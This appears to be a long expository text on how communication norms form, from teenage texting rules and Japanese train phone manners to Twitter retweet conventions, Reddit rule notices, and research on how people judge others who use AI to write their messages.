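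Three of the thirteen students felt no pressure to answer quickly, but all three knew the rule, and one student's friends often scolded her for being slow. The injunctive norm therefore applied even to people who did not follow it. Some couples were in touch so constantly that they told each other when they were about to have a bath.

The British logs suggest a looser rule. In *Wan2tlk?*, Grinter and Eldridge sorted the ten teenagers' 477 messages into 223 conversations and found that 113 of these were single messages with no text in reply. Some needed no reply, such as a reminder to bring money for a school trip, and others were followed by a phone call or a meeting. But most of the single messages the teenagers sent invited an answer. One boy, who shared his phone with his family, did not respond to a message from somebody who had had a big fight and didn't know what to do.

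The white lie about not having noticed a message works only if the sender can't check. In November 2014 the messaging service WhatsApp began showing two blue ticks when a recipient had opened a message. Users complained because the ticks removed an excuse that had made the reply rule bearable, and within weeks the company let them switch the ticks off.

### Text first, then call

The ten British teenagers sent 35 messages, about one in seven of their total, to arrange a telephone call. Calling a home telephone was cheaper than calling a mobile, and texting first meant the friend would be standing next to it when it rang, so no parent picked up. Late at night, they could also text to check whether a friend was awake before a call woke the whole family. These reasons had little to do with sparing the friend an interruption.

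The Japanese students had a similar rule for a different reason. All but two texted to ask whether they could call, unless they were sure the other person was at home. They did this largely because the other person might be on a train, where nobody was supposed to talk on the phone.

Before long most teenagers no longer had to worry about the family telephone. Bruns (2007), in *Mobile Phones and Teenage Emancipation*, notes from a talk by the Norwegian sociologist Rich Ling that nearly all teenagers in Norway had their own mobile by then. The habit of asking first continued even when parents were no longer likely to answer, perhaps because mobiles created a new problem. Someone who rang a house could assume that whoever answered was at home and able to talk, but someone who rings a mobile can't tell whether the other person is in a lecture, in a shop or with other people.

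### The quiet train

Japanese students were working around a rule that came from adults. Most trains and buses carried signs against mobile phones, and announcements repeated the message every few minutes. Ito and Okabe observed people using phones on trains more than a hundred times, and almost all were typing. They never saw anybody start a call, and people who received one ended it almost at once. In the diaries, the only person to make a call on public transport was a student on a late bus. She rang her boyfriend when the last other passenger got off, and hung up two minutes later when more people got on.

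Passengers had not always been so obedient. Trends in Japan (2000) reported that many people did not turn off their phones even when asked, because they were afraid of missing business. The companies argued mainly, at the time, that radio waves might disturb heart pacemakers. They kept asking people to switch off completely near seats reserved for elderly and disabled passengers until Osaka Metro (2014) announced that 25 companies in western Japan would require this only on crowded trains. The government had revised its advice on pacemakers the year before, and the companies hoped more passengers would follow a milder rule.

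Passengers came to obey the ban on talking but often ignored the request to switch off. A phone conversation disturbs everybody in the carriage, and they can glare at the offender, while a silent phone in a pocket bothers no one and nobody can see whether it is on. Passengers could also text instead of talking. Professor Masato Ishikawa of Meiji University, quoted in Manabink's *Changing Manners in Japan*, thought that people mind a conversation between fellow passengers less than a phone call because they are sharing the same space. Mark Twain had noticed how odd half a conversation sounds, and in 1880 he wrote down his wife's side of a telephone call as a comic sketch, according to Smithsonian magazine.

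The railways taught manners persistently. Tokyo Metro has put up a new manners poster every month since 1974, according to Skift (2014), so it had a channel ready when mobile phones arrived. *Effective Countermeasures to Improve Passenger Manners* (Yamauchi, Fujinami and colleagues, 2005) found in surveys of station users that most were aware of the posters and announcements, though this doesn't show that they obeyed them. Guards also helped. On his blog, the economist Chris Blattman quotes a press article in which passengers appeal to a guard, who quietly tells the caller "dame desu", meaning that it isn't allowed.

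It is hard to know how much of the quiet on trains came from the announcements, since passengers also watched each other and may have valued silence anyway. JR Tokai, which runs trains in central Japan, was less strict than neighbouring companies, and comparing behaviour on its trains with behaviour in Tokyo would be a fairer test than any survey of awareness. The companies taught everyone, and interviewees of all ages told Ito and Okabe that they avoided voice calls on public transport. Young people responded by texting more.

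### What other people may read

People had to decide who could look at a phone full of private messages. People in Japan told Ito's research team that they would never answer another person's mobile, even a spouse's, and Ito (2005) writes in *Personal Portable Pedestrian* that looking at someone's handset uninvited was unacceptable. The British teenagers seem to have been freer with each other's phones. They searched friends' address books for numbers, added their own, and deleted people they disliked. One boy kept adding his number to certain phones and kept finding it gone. The two customs may differ less than they appear to, since handing a friend your phone invites them to look at it.

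By the late 2000s, classmates, cousins, teachers and a mother might all read a teenager's social network page. Drawing on interviews with well over a hundred teenagers around the United States, mostly between 2006 and 2010, the American researchers danah boyd and Alice Marwick argued that teenagers wanted privacy very much but relied more on shared understandings than on website settings to get it. Many adults had concluded that people who posted so much did not care about privacy.

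One girl, whom Boyd and Marwick call Carmen, had just broken up with her boyfriend and did not want to alarm her mother, who read her Facebook page. She posted a line from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her mother thought she was cheerful. Her friends, who had recently watched the Monty Python film in which men sing the song while being crucified, got in touch to ask what was wrong. Boyd and Marwick call this social steganography, after the art of hiding a message inside something that anyone can see.

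Other teenagers protected their privacy by removing content. Shamika deleted comments soon after reading them, because an old remark could start a quarrel. Mikalah deactivated her Facebook account each time she logged off and restored it by logging back in. Adults who looked for her during the day found nothing, and her friends could write to her there only when she was online to see their messages.

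Teenagers also told boyd and Marwick that a post addressed to friends was for friends, even if others could open it. They thought a parent who joined in was being rude, like a stranger at the next café table who comments on the conversation. Party-line subscribers had been told much the same about picking up the receiver, and the curious still listened. The interviews show clearly how teenagers reasoned, but not how many kept to the rule, and a teenager could do little to a mother who broke it. Carmen's method was more reliable because it worked without her mother's cooperation, as long as her mother didn't know the film.

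Snapchat, a messaging app that began in 2011 and became popular with teenagers, built some of this into its design. Pictures disappeared after the recipient looked at them. If the recipient took a screenshot, the app notified the sender, so people who broke the rule revealed themselves, as with the Olivetti cameras that Marx admired.

### Whether the young led

Teenagers clearly texted earlier and more than most adults, but they led adults only if they caused them to behave differently. Adults could have reached the same rules by themselves once they had the same phones. Or adults may never have changed, and the rules may have become common because the teenagers grew up.

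There is some direct evidence of children teaching their parents. Grinter and Eldridge mention teenagers showing their working parents how to text. One mother in the Japanese study had learned to wake her daughter by sending her a message, which worked better than shouting upstairs. A father writing in Smithsonian magazine's *How Digital Devices Change the Rules of Etiquette* recalls that his son, then at college, threatened to stop answering if he kept sending texts longer than two sentences. These examples come from individual families, and the last is as much a joke as a rule, but they show children influencing their parents.

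Adults also had their own reasons to use mobiles. Ling and Yttri (2002), in *Hyper-coordination via mobile phones in Norway*, drew on group interviews from 1999 and found that parents who both worked were already using mobiles to rearrange their plans during the day. In Japan, the gap in ownership between students and the whole population had almost closed by July 2002, when 76% of students and 74% of the population had a mobile. According to The Japan Times (2018), newspaper complaints about phone manners faded around 2003, probably because the people complaining had become users. By 2007 members of parliament were fiddling with their phones during sessions, which a senior legislator called shameful.

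The rule against unannounced calls is the best candidate for a rule that adults took from the young. In a 2011 survey by the Pew Research Center, 53% of American adults who texted still preferred a call, and 31% preferred a text. In a 2024 survey of 2,000 people in Britain for the price-comparison site Uswitch, nearly 70% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred a text, a quarter said they never answered calls, and more than half associated an unexpected call with bad news. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they can't measure a change. The British survey is also weak evidence that older people adopted a rule from the young. Grinter and Eldridge's ten teenagers would have been about 40 by 2024, too old for the age group that reported the strongest dislike of calls.

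Older people have another reason not to answer the phone. Pew found in 2020 that about eight in ten American adults generally did not answer their mobile when they did not know the number, and years of automated sales calls and fraud are an obvious explanation. Email had a similar problem with spam, but software did much of the filtering there, while phone users screened calls themselves.

Several of the young people's rules depended on their circumstances or on the phones of the time. The half-hour limit on replies suits people with a few close friends and long evenings at home, but somebody in meetings all day could not keep to it. In the Japanese figures for 2002, 92% of students said they read a message as soon as it arrived, against 68% of the whole population (Ito and Okabe give the same 68.1% for a second question, so one of the two may be a mistake). Ito and Okabe also found that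 married couples who lived together used messages mostly for practical matters. If so, many of the students will have stopped announcing their baths by message once they lived with a partner. The clipped spelling that so annoyed Humphrys lost much of its purpose when phones got full keyboards and messages stopped costing 10p.

The case that teenagers led is stronger where companies noticed what they were doing and built it into products for everyone. Japanese firms had issued pagers to salespeople so that the office could tell them to call in. In the early 1990s teenage girls began using pagers to send each other messages in number codes, and Okabe says in WNYC Studios' *Moshi Moshi* that the girls could decide on their own rules and manners. Between 1995 and 1998 they also took up mobile phones, which had been business equipment, and manufacturers began designing and advertising them for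 girls. Companies later built deletion into widely used products too. Instagram copied Snapchat's vanishing posts in 2016, and WhatsApp, which people of all ages use, added disappearing messages in 2020. Its users no longer had to erase conversations by hand, as Shamika had.

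## Social media: user-made conventions and posted rules

Twitter opened to the public in 2006, limited messages ("tweets") to 140 characters and made most of them visible to anyone, so researchers could later search for the first person who did something new and for everybody who copied it. By contrast, nobody recorded how the habit of deleting messages spread among teenagers before Instagram and WhatsApp built it into their products.

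The best-measured habit is retweeting, or passing on someone else's message to your own followers with credit. Twitter had no feature for it at first, so users copied the message into a new one and typed something to show that the words came from another person.

### Seven ways to credit a message

Kooti, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks*, searched 1.7 billion tweets, nearly every public tweet from March 2006 to September 2009. They also had the profiles of 52 million users and a list of who followed whom. They studied the four most common ways of marking a retweet and three rarer ones, and counted anyone who had used a marker at least once as an adopter.

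| Marker | First use found | Adopters | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| via | 16 March 2007 | 751,547 | 5.4 million |
| HT | 22 October 2007 | 8,346 | 23,000 |
| Retweet | 1 November 2007 | 36,601 | 111,000 |
| Retweeting | 5 January 2008 | 50,400 | 297,000 |
| RT | 25 January 2008 | 1,836,852 | 53.2 million |
| R/T | 20 June 2008 | 5,300 | 29,000 |
| Recycling symbol | 16 September 2008 | 3,305 | 18,000 |

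"Via" needed no explanation because it was ordinary English. "HT", short for "heard through" or "hat tip", may have come from blogs, where writers used it to thank whoever had pointed them to something. "Retweet" made sense only to people who knew what a tweet was. Around the start of 2008, the makers of Twhirl, a popular program for reading and writing tweets, asked users how they wanted a retweet to name its sender.

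"RT" appeared a few weeks later, when a user called TDavid passed on a news report about a fire at the Monte Carlo in Las Vegas. The message was exactly 140 characters long, and using "Retweet" instead of "RT" would have put it five characters over the limit. TDavid had already used both "via" and "Retweet", so "RT" was mainly an abbreviation to save space.

In the naming game every word is as good as any other, but on Twitter a short marker left more room for the message. Shortness can't be the whole explanation, because "HT" is as short as "RT". But people used "HT" to credit a source without implying that they were repeating its words, and "R/T" appeared five months after "RT" and had no advantage over it. The recycling symbol took up a single character, and one of Twitter's founders recommended it and another passed the recommendation on. It still attracted the fewest adopters, probably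 because people couldn't type it and had to copy it from somewhere else.

"RT" accounted for 90% of all marked retweets, but "via" remained in use. The figures imply that at least half a million people used both. Readers can understand "via" at first sight, so people who used it were at no disadvantage for being in the minority. In the 2018 critical-mass experiment, by contrast, players who were naming a face lost money whenever the names they chose did not match.

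### Why no single user was decisive

The first thousand adopters of each marker typically had about a hundred times as many followers as an ordinary user, and many described themselves with words such as "developer" and "geek". Four in five were among the top 1% of users on PageRank, a measure of how central somebody is in a network. People who tweeted constantly would have been the first to need a way to credit others. But the early adopters of the markers that failed were just as popular as those of "RT", so well-connected supporters can't explain why "RT" won.

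Kooti and colleagues then asked how much each early adopter had mattered. For each one, they counted the other adopters who could have learned of the marker only through that person, directly or through a chain of people. For "RT", the most important early adopter accounted for 0.5% of the others, and even for the recycling symbol the figure was only 4.9%. Most adopters followed several people who already used the marker, so they would have seen it even if one of those people had never joined Twitter. Of the first thousand people to use "RT", 139 followed nobody who had already used it, so they either learned it elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

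This method has weaknesses. The list of who followed whom dates from September 2009, so some people may have begun following an earlier adopter only after adopting the marker themselves. Following someone also doesn't prove that a person learned the marker from them. And the makers of programs such as Twhirl could introduce one marker to thousands of users at once, an influence that a map of followers would not show.

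In a companion paper, *Predicting Emerging Social Conventions in Online Social Networks*, Kooti, Mason and colleagues (2012) tried to predict which retweet marker each person would choose. About 97% of adopters had seen a marker used by people they followed before using it themselves, but this did little to predict their choice because most had seen several markers. The best model was right in 61% of cases, 22% better than its baseline. A marker's popularity across Twitter predicted people's choices better than its popularity among the accounts they followed. That fits the idea that people were coordinating, because somebody who retweets wants strangers to understand the marker too.

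### What people owed the author

Twitter users shared a marker for retweets but did not agree on how faithfully to copy the original. *Tweet, Tweet, Retweet* (boyd, Golder and Lotan, 2010), a study conducted in the spring and summer of 2009, found that some users tried to keep as much of the original text as they could, while others cut whatever they thought inessential. The researchers put their questions to boyd's own Twitter followers, who were probably more interested in the matter than most users.

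Everyone had to compromise, because credit took up space. TDavid's "RT @BreakingNewsOn:" and the space after it took 20 of the 140 characters allowed. A message that had passed through three people could easily run out of room for all their names, and most users named just one.

The person they dropped was sometimes the author. In one of the paper's examples, boyd announced a new blog post from her account, zephoria. A second user retweeted it, and a third credited both. A fourth credited only the second user, so readers would have taken boyd's words for someone else's. The fourth user also added "Always insightful!" at the end, where it looked like part of the original.

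Users disagreed less about what a retweet implied. Many took it as approval unless the sender put a comment in front. Some later began to write "MT", for "modified tweet", to show that they had changed the wording. Nobody could enforce this convention, since a reader had to find the original to see what had changed.

### The hashtag becomes a link

Twitter had already turned other habits of its users into features. In August 2007 Chris Messina, a web designer, suggested grouping messages on the same subject by putting # before a word. He took the idea from Internet Relay Chat, an older system that used the sign to mark the names of discussion channels, so the hashtag began as an analogy. Twitter thought hashtags were too technical for ordinary people. But that October, users followed wildfires in California under the tag #sandiegofire, and the habit spread.

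In July 2009 Twitter made every hashtag a link to other messages with the same tag. Newcomers could then learn what a hashtag did by clicking on one, without anyone having to explain it. Users still decided which tags to write and what they meant, so the convention stayed much the same.

### The button of 2009

Twitter was less accommodating with the retweet. In August 2009 it announced that it would "formalize" the convention, which it called "a bit cumbersome" (Twitter, 2009). That November its chief executive, Evan Williams, explained the design in a blog post, *Why Retweet Works the Way It Does* (Williams, 2009). He complained that readers mistook the retweeter for the author, that people changed each other's words to make them fit, and that spammers typed fake retweets in which well-known people appeared to recommend things. If five friends retweeted the same message, a reader got five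 copies.

The new button solved these problems by sending the original message on unchanged. It took two clicks, and the message appeared under the author's name and picture, with the retweeter's name in small type underneath. Readers saw only the first copy of a retweeted message, and could switch off retweets from anyone who sent too many. Retweeters could not add comments. Williams said that this was mainly for simplicity and that the company might allow comments later.

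Users had disagreed about whether to credit the author, the person who found the message, or everyone who had passed it along. The retweet button credited the author. If Ann wrote a message, Ben retweeted it, and Cara retweeted it after seeing it from Ben, Cara's followers saw Ann's name and Cara's but not Ben's.

On a mailing list for internet researchers, Bryson and boyd (2009) objected that the retweet design ignored what people were doing. Mary Bryson, a professor in Vancouver, decided whether to follow a link by looking at who had recommended it, and expected to ignore messages that arrived under a stranger's name. Her concern overstated the loss, since the retweet still showed the recommender's name. SiliconANGLE (2009), a technology news site, thought this kind of retweet needed a different name, perhaps "Relay", because nobody could edit it or trace it back through the people who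 had shared it.

Williams had promised that people could go on retweeting in the old way. Jason Grigsby, a web developer, planned to do so. But as Grigsby (2009), in *Twitter's New Retweet is Broken and How to Fix It*, explains, his favourite iPhone app soon adopted the new method and started to phase out the old one. A company can leave a habit legal and still make it scarce, because most people do what their software makes easy. (Email programs did the same to Hambridge's rule against quoting whole messages.)

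Some people still typed their retweets for years so they could add their own comments. In 2015 Twitter let users attach a comment above the original message, which left the author's words intact.

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, the company went further and prompted everyone who pressed the button to write a comment first, hoping they would think before sharing. People wrote more comments, but 45% of these consisted of a single word of agreement. Total sharing, with or without comments, fell by 20%, and the company removed the prompt in December.

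### Posting the rules

A convention for marking retweets needs little enforcement because few users gain by ignoring it, but rules against insults or jokes are harder to enforce because some people enjoy breaking them. On Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities, volunteers called moderators write such rules and delete comments that break them. One of the largest communities, r/science, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators in 2016.

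Moderators there worried that posting the rules prominently might discourage people from commenting, or even prompt some to break the rules. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a 29-day experiment he ran with them. Software placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions of new research. The moderators altered their page so that they couldn't see which discussions had the notice, and went on deleting comments as usual. The notice, which Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces, welcomed readers, mentioned the 1,200 moderators and listed what they would remove: jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic remarks.

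The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by people who had never commented there before. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had about a 52% chance of following the rules. With it, the chance rose by about eight percentage points. The notice did not put people off, since it increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. (An earlier analysis of the same experiment had put the increase at 38%, so the direction is more certain than the size.)

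Together, the two effects may not have saved the moderators any work. Suppose that without the notice, newcomers would have written 100 comments and moderators would have deleted 48. With the notice, newcomers write 170, and about 60% follow the rules. That makes 102 acceptable comments, up from 52, but moderators now have 68 to delete. Matias notes that the number of deleted comments may have gone up.

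He also points out that the software could observe only people who commented, so the experiment can't tell whether the notice taught some newcomers to behave better or attracted better-behaved people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The experiment can't show how much harassment the notice prevented either, because Matias counted every deleted comment, including harmless jokes. The notice both taught the rules and warned that many people were enforcing them, so either the instruction or the threat of a sanction could explain any improvement in behavior.

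Placement probably mattered too. Hambridge's 1995 netiquette guidelines reached newcomers who went looking for them, while the notice on r/science appeared at the top of the discussion newcomers were about to join. Reddit later added a feature, described in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), that lets moderators write rules that trigger a message while someone is drafting a post. In a randomised trial with nearly 98,000 people in 33 communities, this guidance meant that more posts escaped deletion and moderators had fewer reports to review, but it did not make the people who received it more active afterwards.

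Reminders do much less without moderators or a community to support them. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a realistic imitation of a social media feed. On entering, people saw one of seven kinds of message, including what other users did, what others thought one ought to do, and a reminder about their own reputation. None of the seven significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts, and telling them what others did made them engage more with fairly harmless ones. The study doesn't contradict Matias's result, because its participants had no moderators or community and saw the message before the feed rather than beside a particular post. But it counts against the idea that a polite reminder is enough by itself.

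### Rewards for outrage

Social media users also learn from likes and shares what their audience wants, which may differ from what the rules require. A forbidden joke on r/science can collect plenty of votes before a moderator finds it.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), the psychologist William Brady and three colleagues tested whether such rewards change behaviour. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and used it to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When users received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they expressed more of it the next day. The effect was small. Doubling the reward predicted about 2% to 3% more outrage, but a user may get such feedback every day for years.

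The Twitter data alone could not show that the rewards caused the change, because a shocking event might increase both outrage and likes. Brady's team therefore ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 240 participants in total. People who got more approval for outraged posts than for neutral ones learned to choose the outraged ones. Users also copied the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes affected people's behaviour less, presumably because users could already see what was normal.

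The study shows how people could learn to break a community's stated rules, though it doesn't show them doing so, because outrage is often justified and Twitter had no rule against it. *Morality in the anthropocene* argues that punishing wrongdoers served people well in small groups whose members depended on each other, and that newsfeeds exploit the same instinct among strangers. Someone who denounces a neighbour in a village has to go on living next door, while someone who denounces a stranger online may face no consequences and get hundreds of likes.

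Ranking adds to the effect. Most large platforms no longer show posts in chronological order, but favour those likely to get a reaction. According to a research summary in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, hostility towards the other political side strongly predicts how much reaction a post gets. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

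Ranking can therefore distort the descriptive norm. Suppose 5% of a community's posts are abusive, and the software shows each of them four times as often as an ordinary post. About 17% of the posts members see will be abusive. They will reasonably conclude that abuse is common and that others tolerate it, whatever the notice at the top of the page says. Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment on dividing money suggests that this impression will outweigh the notice.

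### Whether AI belongs in the conversation

Some users left Twitter, particularly after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, for networks where no single company decides what everyone sees. Mastodon consists of independent servers with their own rules. On Bluesky, people can choose separate services for hosting their posts, selecting what they read and moderating it. Decisions about AI on these networks fall to users, volunteers and developers, who often disagree. Early in 2026 Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for designing a personal feed, and its account soon became the second most blocked on the network.

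Press reports attributed this to users who were simply against AI. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind the reaction. Between June and August they interviewed 20 people who used Bluesky, Mastodon or both, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had some technical experience with the networks, and some ran servers or moderated. The interviewer described seven uses of generative AI and asked people to think aloud about each. In four, AI wrote a post from bullet points, made a picture to go with one, shortened a post or corrected its grammar. In the other three, it summarised a feed, selected posts for it or helped users work out what they wanted to see.

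Hardly anyone accepted or rejected all seven. Some people objected to the technology itself, citing its energy use, its errors, its training on artists' work without their permission, and its control by a few large companies. One interviewee, who called the social costs "pretty indisputable", would reconsider some opinions if AI used less energy and its training data were paid for. Another worried less about a small model running on the user's own computer. People also wanted to be able to switch AI features off.

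Most of the argument about posts was over whether the words still belonged to the person posting. AI could shorten a message or correct its grammar and keep the meaning, but when it expanded a few bullet points or invented a picture, it could add things the person had never meant. One interviewee saw that AI might give a voice to people who were afraid to write, but asked, "is it their voice?" Another did not mind who had produced the words as long as somebody took responsibility for the result. A third was happy for AI to shorten an announcement but not a message in which somebody had "poured out [their] heart". People were more positive about AI translations and AI descriptions of pictures for blind readers, because these helped people take part.

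Several wanted disclosure of AI use, but they differed on what it should include. One would accept a general note on a person's profile, another wanted a clear label on each picture, and a third expected an explanation of how AI had helped with text as well as images. For feeds that AI selects, some thought a label was not enough and wanted to know how the selection worked. A rule to "disclose AI" would therefore hide a good deal of disagreement about what to disclose.

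Some interviewees changed their minds as they talked. One started with "AI bad!" but ended up finding several uses acceptable. Another found that they were "not as anti-AI as I might have thought". The interviewee quoted in the paper's title first worried that summaries would separate writers from their readers, then realised that a summary could explain why everyone was suddenly discussing something. Others kept their general view but became clearer about its limits.

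These changes are weaker evidence than they look. The interviewees were volunteers who spoke privately to a researcher for a $30 gift card. Nobody argued with them, and some may have softened their views out of politeness. The interviews can't show what they would write in public, where praising AI may draw many angry replies. If many users privately accept AI translation or picture descriptions but see only blanket condemnation of AI, this may be a case of pluralistic ignorance. Twenty interviews are too few to establish that, but a survey asking users for both their own opinion and their guess about everyone else's could.

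One interviewee proposed letting people signal whether AI systems may use their posts, and then interact mainly with others whose preferences are compatible. Mastodon already makes something like this possible, since each server can set its own rule about AI. But a post can travel to another server, where readers may have agreed to a different rule.

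## AI-written messages between people

The Bluesky and Mastodon users who disagreed about AI were mostly thinking of posts that anybody could read. A message to one friend, partner or colleague is different, because the recipient may take it as evidence of how much the sender cares or how carefully they thought about the work. Few people mind if software corrects the spelling in such a message, but many would be hurt to learn that it had written their partner's wedding vows. Most cases fall between these, and people have no agreed rule for them.

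The artist Olivia Tai has collected examples of the resulting unease. On more than a dozen occasions, she has set up a "confession box" in the Bay Area, New York or Denver and invited passers-by to write down their AI secrets. *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the project. One person had used AI for a break-up text, another for every message to a boyfriend, and another for an 80th-birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother. People who feel no guilt about using AI were unlikely to stop at a confession box, so the slips can't show how common the guilt is.

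### Guilt and the greeting card

Danielle Hass, a Kennesaw State University professor whom the Associated Press interviewed, has run experiments on the guilt people feel about sending AI-written messages. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined sending emotional messages to loved ones. In every scenario, they felt guiltier about a message AI had written than about one they had written themselves. People who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't.

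People felt no guilt about sending a greeting card with a printed message, but they felt as guilty about sending a message a friend had secretly written for them as about sending one written by AI. Givi and colleagues conclude that the guilt comes from taking credit for somebody else's words, since recipients know that the sender didn't write a card's printed message. The guilt was weaker when the recipient was only an acquaintance or when the message never reached anyone. Because participants only imagined sending the messages, the experiments can't show whether guilt stops people from sending them. On one of the slips in Tai's box, someone wrote that they had used AI to win an argument and weren't proud of it.

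People may object to AI-written personal messages even when the sender is open about using AI. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, by Scott Claessens and two colleagues at the University of Kent, reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants gave their opinions of people who had used AI for various tasks. Participants criticised AI use much less for computer code or a schedule than for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. People who used it for personal messages seemed less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even when they were honest about it, gave good reasons and finished the message themselves.

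Claessens told the Associated Press that people want effort from their friends and partners because it shows they are invested in the relationship. The idea is older than computers. Collins notes in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that a character in George Bernard Shaw's play *Candida* jokes about a machine that writes love letters and wonders whether they would mean anything.

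People accept greeting cards even though they take little effort, so effort alone can't explain why AI-written messages are received differently. The reason may be that everyone knows what a card involves. The recipient can see that the sender chose it, signed it and remembered the date, and expects no more than that. With an AI-written message, even when the sender admits to using AI, the recipient still has to guess how much of it the sender thought about.

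### Recipients who suspect nothing

Outside experiments, recipients seldom know that AI wrote a message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thanks, a nanny application, a cover letter for an office job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, but participants received different information about their source. They then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence. In the table, 0 is the average rating.

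| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. But the comparison is extreme, because many people edit what AI gives them. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment on apologies, by Glikson and Asscher, in which AI did less damage when it only translated the message or corrected its grammar.

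Participants who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word, although nearly half the sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Later work extended the finding to more than 1,300 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*. Participants who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than the rest, and they judged a sender who admitted using it only slightly less harshly.

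### How colleagues judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with more than 4,400 people, on how people are judged for using AI at work. In the first, participants expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, other participants read about employees and did judge the AI users this way.

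The third experiment was a hiring task in which participants had a financial reason to choose well. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) report in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did. Managers who frequently used AI preferred those candidates, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers* (2025). In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty largely disappeared when AI clearly suited the task. The work penalty therefore looks partly like a judgment about whether someone chose the right tool, which people don't apply to personal messages such as love letters.

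People can also be judged less competent for using AI when the work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess the same piece of computer code and told some of them that the engineer had used AI. These reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done a task with or without AI. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on AI entirely. The participants gained nothing from this, so it looks more like enforcing a norm than choosing a capable colleague.

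Workers who disapprove of AI use may rely on it themselves. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers sorted images with the help of AI suggestions. They followed the suggestions less often when the person deciding whether to rehire them could see how much they used AI. Some of them later ranked other workers, and could earn money by predicting who would do best in a second job. They sometimes preferred a worker who had relied less on AI to one who was 10 percentage points more accurate. Their own experience of being judged for using AI did not make them more lenient.

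### What admitting it costs

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone who had not disclosed using AI.

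In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. People who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less normal, then doubted their commitment to the job, and then doubted that the work reflected that person's own judgment. This order comes from a statistical model of people's ratings, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, the loss of trust starts with the impression that using AI is unusual, and should lessen as people get used to it.

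In the spring of 2026, the software company Atlassian tested how 961 American office workers responded when a sender disclosed using AI. Everyone read the same email summarising a business proposal, but only some saw a note saying that the sender had used AI. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for an important project. Senders who explained that AI had helped them support the team and the client did somewhat better than those who said it had saved them time, but not as well as senders who didn't mention AI.

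### The disclosure trap

Zhu and Molnar's ratings can show why a sender might keep quiet about using AI. The sender, Alex, is rated 0.43 after saying nothing and −0.94 after admitting that AI wrote the email. Keeping quiet is risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than admission does. But even if exposure lowered the rating to −2, about twice as bad as admission, Alex would still do better on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure were above 56%. The real chance is usually far lower, because recipients rarely suspect anything and have no reliable way to check a short email.

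When many people hide their use of AI, others get a false picture of how people use it. They don't notice the messages that were edited carefully, so the AI messages they recognise are mostly unedited. The few people who admit to using AI therefore look like a careless minority, and others keep penalising them, which gives more people a reason to hide it. This pluralistic ignorance can keep a norm from settling, because people can't agree on when AI use is acceptable if hardly anybody will say when they use it.

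Direct evidence that people misjudge how common AI messages are is weaker than it looks. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, while 46% of the participants themselves had done so in the past two weeks. But the participants were paid to take an online survey, and people who do that probably use AI more than most. A national survey a few months earlier had found only 39% of working-age adults using generative AI for any purpose, so the guess may have been too high. Stronger evidence is that participants guessed a lower figure, 34%, for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues than for Americans in general.

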